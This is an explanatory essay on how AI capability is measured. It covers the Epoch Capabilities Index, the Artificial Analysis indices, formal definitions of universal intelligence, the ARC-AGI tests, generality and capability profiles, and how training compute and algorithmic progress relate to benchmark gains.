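A score built this way works best when every model has taken the same tests. This is rarely possible over several years, because new models get nearly everything right on the old tests and old models could hardly answer anything on the new ones. Schools and examination boards face the same problem when students take different exams. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that AI testing needs the same kind of framework.

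The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe it. Each AI model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

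$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The predicted score is close to 0% when capability is far below difficulty and close to 100% when it is far above. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

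Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the figures for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. For WeirdML the exponent is $-0.08 \times 4.6 = -0.368$, and the predicted score is $1/(1 + e^{-0.368}) = 1/1.692$, or 59%. For ARC-AGI the exponent is $-0.966$ and the prediction is 72%. The formula gives these predictions for GPT-5 and three other models:

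| Model | ECI | Predicted WeirdML score | Predicted ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 better than WeirdML does, because its curve is steep and rises from failure to success within a few points on the ability scale. But it is nearly useless for comparing the two newest models, whose predicted scores differ by only half a percentage point. Because benchmarks saturate in this way, an index needs new ones as models improve.

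Models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models connect them. Suppose, using made-up figures, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model took only the easier one and scored 50%. A new model took only the harder one and scored 88%. A middle model took both, scoring 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one. By the formula, a score of 50% means a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, and 88% means a capability 20 points above it. The middle model is therefore 20 points ahead of the old one, and the new model is 20 points ahead of the middle one, which puts the new model 40 points ahead of the old one.

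The links are less regular in real data, and the software has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best match the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths were missing. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

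The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose two values to set the scale, as Celsius did for the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

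Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which was 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale's zero is arbitrary, as with IQ, so the 24-point lead doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the steps comes from the statistical model's assumptions.

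The index is calculated only from benchmark results, without release dates or training compute. When newer models or those with more compute score higher, the pattern comes from the test results, so researchers can use the index to check how closely capability follows compute. They can also look for changes in the pace of progress, such as the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

Since November 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian method that gives each model a score and a range of plausible values, as well as the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the new method changed scores by only about one point on average. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty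 because they define the scale.

### How much one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a model's capabilities. They used one because it was the simplest thing to try, then checked how well it worked. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results, and for those with more than 25, it accounted for 71%. They had fitted the formula to these same scores, so this is better evidence that it summarizes results well than that it predicts new ones.

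A harder check used a measure from outside the index, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of METR's models, then tested it on the rest. The combined score explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better than the combined score, but with much less data. This is probably the best evidence for combining tests, since the combined score predicted performance on long tasks better than a typical benchmark did.

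Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed 39 benchmarks, again found that one dimension dominated, and named what was left after removing it "Claudiness". Developers' different priorities seem to affect the results, but much less than general ability does.

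Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. A highly specialised system can get a low general score despite being excellent in its field.

Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train their models to do well on popular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and using leaderboards that report every result.

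A general score is safer for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them, because removing doubtful benchmarks seems to have little effect on the order but can change the distances. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper at a given level of quality. Dropping the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data left the ranking almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998. But it moved the estimated yearly change in price by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the main estimate of a 0.73 log point fall.

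Like a FLOP count, the ECI has no maximum and needs no norm group of people, but it can only measure ability within the range its tests cover. To include a model, Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. If Claude Fable 5.2 scored as the formula predicts on WeirdML and ARC-AGI, neither result would count towards the four. Epoch AI could not give an ECI score to a model that answered nearly everything correctly until somebody wrote harder questions and worked out how to mark the answers.

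### The Artificial Analysis indices

A simpler way to combine tests is to average them, as Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, contains nine evaluations in four categories that each count for 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the weights within the categories, which range from 5% for questions about long PDF documents to 15% for a set of programming tasks in real open-source projects.

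The index's arithmetic is easy to follow. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10%, so a model that gains 10 percentage points on it gains one point on the index. In the ECI, a test's weight depends on its estimated difficulty and slope, so few readers could recalculate a score by hand. But the company sets the index's weights by its own judgement, and the data don't show that coding should count exactly as much as science.

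The larger drawback is that the index's contents keep changing. The company has to replace tests when they become too easy or when their questions may have leaked into training data. For version 5, it removed three tests, added two and upgraded three others, and it reported at launch that 60% of the index now came from evaluations with private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.1, whose contents appear in Artificial Analysis' *KI-Trends*, also had nine evaluations, and none is in version 5 in the same form.

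Such changes can abruptly alter the gaps between scores. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at its maximum reasoning effort than at its lowest in the old version, and 20 points higher in the new one. Both gaps widened because the test had changed. For the same reason, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 58, the highest when version 5 launched, is not comparable with a 58 on an earlier version.

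This makes the Intelligence Index a poor basis for claims about long-term progress. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, switched from the index to the ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the index had re-scored only the newest models.

Artificial Analysis responded to the problem by launching a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. The Progress Index uses item response theory, like the ECI, and Artificial Analysis describes its scale as consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for its charts of capability over time, while the Intelligence Index remains the measure for ranking current models.

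## The case for other definitions, or for no single number

Anyone who combines test scores has to choose the tests, and a different choice can change the result. Some researchers would therefore define intelligence first and derive the test from the definition. Others doubt that intelligence is a single quantity.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known formal definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They drew on some 70 earlier definitions and took their common core to be an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

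$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in E} 2^{-K(\nu)} \, V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks an action after any sequence of events. Each $\nu$ is an environment, which responds to every action with an observation and a reward, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. $V_\nu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\nu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the facts.

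Suppose there are only two environments, both games with a left and a right button. In the constant game, the left button always pays. In the alternating game, left pays on odd turns and right on even turns. If the shortest programs for them are 2 and 4 bits long (real ones would be much longer), their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. One agent always presses left, which earns 1 in the constant game and 0.5 in the alternating game. The other alternates, and earns 0.5 and 1. Their scores are

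$$\Upsilon_{\text{left}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.5) = 0.281 \qquad \Upsilon_{\text{alt}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{16}(1) = 0.188$$

The first agent ranks higher because it is perfect at the simpler game. An agent that tried both buttons and worked out which game it was playing would lose a few rewards at first, but could come close to 0.3125, the maximum for these two games. In this way, adaptable agents score higher on the measure than specialised ones.

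The definition needs no norm group of people and no list of tests. It has a true zero, which IQ lacks, but it also has a ceiling, because the weights add up to at most 1. An agent that scored 0.01 could become at most a hundred times as intelligent on this measure. The top score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

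Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes estimating it instead. A tester generates programs from random bits, runs the agent in the environment each program defines, and averages the agent's rewards. A plain average is enough because random bits produce short programs more often than long ones, in about the proportions the formula requires.

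Hutter himself co-wrote the more damaging criticism, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The length of a program depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. A language with a built-in command for alternation might need 2 bits for the alternating game and 4 for the constant one, which would swap the games' weights and therefore the two agents' scores. Leike and Hutter explain that the choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, where changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. A predictor sees what happened even when its guess was wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If an agent's starting assumptions make it avoid an action, it may never find out that they were wrong.

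To show how much the score can depend on the reference machine, Leike and Hutter chose an arbitrary behaviour and constructed a machine that gives great weight to one environment. In that environment, any departure from the chosen behaviour leads to "hell", their term for zero reward forever. Choosing the machine this way can bring the score of any behaviour that a program can carry out, including pressing left forever, arbitrarily close to the maximum. It can also bring the score of AIXI, built on an ordinary machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

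Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find a natural reference machine, which could replace contrived ones like these, have failed and that no answer is in sight. Choosing a machine by convention would not help as much as it does with temperature. The warmer of two days is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. This seems right, because the verbal definition describes well what a general test should cover, but the formula does not settle how much each environment should count.

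### Skill-acquisition efficiency and ARC-AGI

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent performs. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance shows only skill, and that a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as calling intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process". Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

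$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose, in made-up units, that two systems reach the same level at a new card game with a difficulty of 10. Both start with priors of 10, but one needs 40 units of experience and the other needs 990. The first scores 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, and the second scores 10/(10 + 990), or 0.01, although they would get equal results on a test of playing strength.

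Measuring these quantities exactly runs into the same problem of finding shortest programs, so Chollet also proposed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, and most people find them easy. Each has its own rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret, so memorised answers help little.

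The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, added harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and changed the format for ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026). The third version consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures action efficiency, the number of actions a player needs to solve a game the first time they play it. An AI beats the test if, on average, it needs no more actions than people do in games it has never seen.

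ARC Prize also publishes the cost per task on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which treats it as a key measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. But cost in dollars also depends on chip prices and profit margins, so it is only a rough measure of the efficiency in Chollet's definition.

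The table shows how far scores have risen, with costs where known. "Adapter" means software that preserves a model's reasoning between moves.

| Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 75.7% | within a $10,000 limit for the test |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 with 172 times the compute | 87.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 per task |
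| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2026 | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,098 for the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 for the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapter | 100% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best competition entry, 2026 | 72.56% | – |

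The o3 results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. GPT-4o had scored only 5% earlier that year. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, and the last 12 points took 172 times the compute, so part of the gain came from extra training data and compute, as Chollet had warned could happen.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition was 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so these gains did not come from large budgets. The entry described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 per chip-hour,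 the run would cost $48, or less than 50 cents for each of the more than 100 puzzles.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Astra also cost less to test when it reasoned for longer, because it needed fewer actions. With the standard setup, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort.

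The same model can get very different scores depending on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official setup had understated GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. With reasoning retained and histories compressed, Sol reached 38.3%. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer are acceptable if the developer clearly reports both the settings and the cost.

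Astra's AGI score depended a great deal on the model as well as the harness. In a similar setup, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. But the harness did affect the score, which therefore measures a whole system, including its memory. This makes it hard to say how intelligent the model alone is.

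Critics of Chollet's approach question whether such puzzles can represent intelligence at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's supporters can answer that the format has changed, and that models strong at other work still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared, so the test measured something other benchmarks missed. With ARC-AGI-2 nearly saturated, the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

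A harder problem is that Chollet's definition divides by priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes inside the game. It ignores the trillions of tokens a language model has already processed and any practice on similar games that its developers may have given it. Astra beat the median person on action efficiency, but nobody has shown that it learned more from the same total experience. The ARC tests are good evidence that models have become better at handling unfamiliar puzzles, but their scores can't be tracked as one growing quantity because each new version starts a new scale.

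### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence. They see three assumptions behind tests like ARC: that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability (stability), and that a real property called intelligence produces the results (realism). They keep only the first, and define a model's generality as its expected performance:

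$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task. If 70% of tasks were programming and 30% were translation, a model that scored 0.9 on programming and 0.6 on translation would have a generality of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.81$. Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on $n$ independent tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so using a hundred tasks instead of one would cut the error to roughly a tenth. Real benchmarks overlap, so the gain is probably smaller in practice.

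They support the change by comparing scores on ARC-AGI and LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that do better on ARC-AGI do not always do better on LMArena. This is weak evidence against a general ability, since people may also vote based on style and length, and results from the broader sets of benchmarks in the previous section were mostly consistent with one another.

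Someone who believes in intelligence will object that this agreement needs an explanation. Dhar and colleagues reply that tasks overlap in what they demand, and that models learn methods that work for many of them. If that is enough to produce the correlations, a hidden quantity called intelligence adds nothing to the evaluation. This argument is persuasive for choosing a model to do a job, but a claim about an intelligence explosion still faces the difficulty that somebody has to choose $Q$. The formula has the same form as Legg and Hutter's, with $Q$ replacing their simplicity weights, and changing $Q$ can likewise reverse a ranking.

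Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences. One model might fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails on easy ones. They therefore also consider the curve $\psi_M(h)$, the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$, and measure how widely its successes are spread:

$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}, \qquad S_M^2 = \int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,(h-\bar h_M)^2\,dh$$

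Here $\bar h_M$ is the average difficulty of the tasks at which the model succeeds. A low spread, which gives a high $\Gamma_M$, is supposed to mean dependable success on easier tasks followed by a clean decline. But the formula has a serious flaw as a measure of progress, because $\Gamma_M$ can fall when a model becomes more capable. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has an average of 1, an $S_M^2$ of 2/3, and a $\Gamma_M$ of 1.22. A second model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has an average of 2, an $S_M^2$ of 16/3, and a $\Gamma_M$ of 0.43. The second can do everything the first can and more, yet its score is about a third as high. Dhar and colleagues are right that an evaluation should take the shape of the curve into account, but $\Gamma_M$ is not enough to measure progress on its own.

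### Capability profiles

Another way to avoid hiding differences is to report several results separately, as José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote rubrics describing the levels of 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to individual test questions. As *Scales++* (2025) explains, each rating runs from 0 to 5 and shows how much an ability contributes to completing the task. That paper uses the ratings differently, to choose a small set of questions to stand in for a large benchmark.

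The next step is to measure how a model's success rate changes as each demand rises. This gives an ability level on every scale, and these levels form the model's profile. Suppose a model can handle natural-science questions up to level 4 but spatial reasoning only up to level 2. It will probably fail a question about the shape of a molecule that needs level 3 in both, even though its science level is high enough. An average science score would not explain that failure. Unlike an IQ score, the levels do not depend on which people or models took the test, because they come from the rubrics.

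Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also trained a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from the demand ratings whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. They report high predictive power on questions the assessor had not seen, including some from new tasks and benchmarks. The result matters because a profile made of 18 arbitrary labels would be unlikely to predict results on unfamiliar tests. Conventional benchmark averages predict individual answers poorly.

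A profile can explain why a model answers one question and fails the next. A single general factor cannot, because it describes differences between models across whole tests. But that factor already accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores, so the main argument against profiles is that they may be more detailed than anyone needs. The use of GPT-4o as a rater is a bigger worry, because any rater may find it difficult to place a task on a scale if no person has ever completed it, and those tasks matter most for recognising superintelligence.

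The usual definitions of superintelligence require superiority to humans in nearly every domain, but a model could keep raising its average score by improving only at mathematics and programming. Unlike a single score, a profile would show which abilities had lagged, provided that its scales covered them and that researchers had placed human performance on the same scales.

A profile often does not show which of two models is ahead. If one reaches level 5 in logic and 2 in spatial reasoning, and another reaches 4 in both, ranking them requires weighting the abilities, which brings back the problem of $Q$. A profile also cannot show that intelligence has doubled or that its growth has sped up, because the levels in a rubric may not be equally far apart. However, Good's argument depends on the ability to design better machines, which may not require all 18 abilities. If researchers could identify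 the ones that AI research relies on, they could track just those levels.

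## Whether more computing power means more capability

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla took nearly the same compute to train, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and trained on almost five times as much text. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%.

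Epoch AI's table of ECI scores for models up to December 2025 gives Gopher a score of 104.0, with an error range of 82.3 to 109.5, and Chinchilla a score of 111.0, with a range of 89.9 to 116.4. The ranges overlap heavily, but both extend 21 to 22 points below the score and about 5.5 above it. This suggests that most of the uncertainty is about how far both old models are from the two recent models that fix the scale, and an error in that distance would shift both scores together. The benchmark results also favor Chinchilla, so there is little doubt that it is ahead of Gopher, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

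By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher. Model families that a developer built the same way at different sizes give an idea of how much that extra compute affects capability. The table covers the smallest and largest models in three Meta families, with compute calculated from their parameters and training tokens.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in training compute | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
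|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 7 to 65 billion | 13× | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 to 70 billion | 10× | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 to 405 billion | 51× | 12.3 | 7.2 |

More compute brings more capability when the method stays the same, but the amount varies a lot between model families. The pattern isn't perfect within a family either, since the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored slightly below the 13-billion one. Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher and scored 6.9 points higher. At the Llama 2 rate, that much extra compute adds only about 1.3 points, so most of the gap came from a better balance between model size and training text. To get the other 5.6 points from compute alone, DeepMind would have needed about twice as much.

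### Algorithmic progress

Chinchilla's better balance is an example of algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods or data that gives the same capability for less training compute. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and has an ECI of 114.6. Two years later, Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 116.6 with about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and Microsoft's phi-3-mini reached 117.3 with about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$. Llama 3 8B used 3.5 times less compute than PaLM, and phi-3-mini used 34 times less, or 1.9 and 5.8 times less per year. The larger saving is partly an accounting effect, because phi-3-mini was trained partly on text generated by other models, and its total leaves out the compute those models used.

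Ho and colleagues estimated the general rate by combining their capability scores with training compute and release dates. They assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is a model's capability, $F_m$ is its training compute, $k$ is the capability gained when compute rises, and $b$ is the quality of the model's methods and data. Their scale is the one on which GPT-5 scores 2.65.

They began with $k$. The models in each of Meta's three families share a training recipe, so differences in capability within a family should come mainly from compute. The average slope was 0.168. Ho and colleagues then subtracted $k \ln F_m$ from the capability of each leading model, leaving out distilled models (which learn from a larger one), and found that the remainder, $b$, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

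$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

or about six.

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls fourfold each year using the Llama 2 slope and twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 slope. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Fitting one slope to all models with known compute gives a yearly reduction of only 2.7 times. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a single slope attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for later models that reached the same capability with less compute, and found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10.

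Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. Fivefold growth in training compute would account for $0.168 \times \ln 5 = 0.27$ of that and algorithmic progress for about 0.30, or roughly half each. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of algorithmic progress higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%, and Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. All such splits depend on what is counted as algorithmic progress. In Ho and colleagues' method, $b$ includes anything that raises scores without raising the recorded training compute, such as letting a model reason for longer during the test.

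An experiment can separate the causes better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The texts run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han trained many combinations of recipe and text, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they couldn't compare them by loss when the training text varied.

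At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent. Adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better model design helped about as much with old training data as with new.

Multiplying the two factors gives a 44-fold saving in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual rate would compound to about 47,000-fold over the same period. Part of the difference arises because Patel and Han used only public methods and left out everything after pretraining.

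Scale also matters, because some improvements help only in large models, and GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 94 million times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up figures for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. The design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. Patel and Han themselves think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, since older designs tended to break down as models grew. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

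The experiment gives better evidence about cause, but only for small models. For leading models, the evidence supports only a rough estimate that the computing power needed for the same performance falls severalfold each year.

### What a FLOP total leaves out

Anyone who uses compute as a measure could adjust for algorithmic progress every year. A 2025 article from Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind argues that changes in how developers use compute are a harder problem. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since found other uses for compute, some of which add much more capability per FLOP or aren't counted in the training total.

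Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a large gain in capability from relatively little extra compute. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and had extra training in reasoning, which likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond's science questions and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Some of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer when it answered, but the training made that longer reasoning useful. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved similarly, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

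In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute Google used to train BERT. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and then a student with $5 \times 10^{24}$. If a law counts only the student's own training, the student is below every limit now in force, even if it is nearly as capable as the teacher. If the law adds the teacher's compute, the student is classed among the largest models in the world, even if it is small enough to run on a phone.

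Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, raises the same question. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU's rules count this compute, but Biden's executive order did not. Neither approach accounts for how good the model that wrote the text was, which may matter more than how many FLOP it used. Epoch AI notes that the usual totals also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning.

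Models also use compute after training, when they run. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how developers present this inference compute. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 showed accuracy rising in a nearly straight line as the model used more of it, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 percentage points, adding 30 points takes a thousand times as much. Running a model thousands of times and keeping the best answer can produce a similar line. Ord thinks o1 probably does better than that, but the chart alone can't show whether it does.

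Comparing two models' test scores can exaggerate progress if the models used different amounts of compute. On ARC-AGI, o1 scored at most 32% and o3, only months later, scored up to 88%, but OpenAI never showed the two at the same inference cost. At its highest setting, o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1 at its lowest, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. With costs falling about fourfold a year, Ord calculated that o3's result would take about five years to become affordable.

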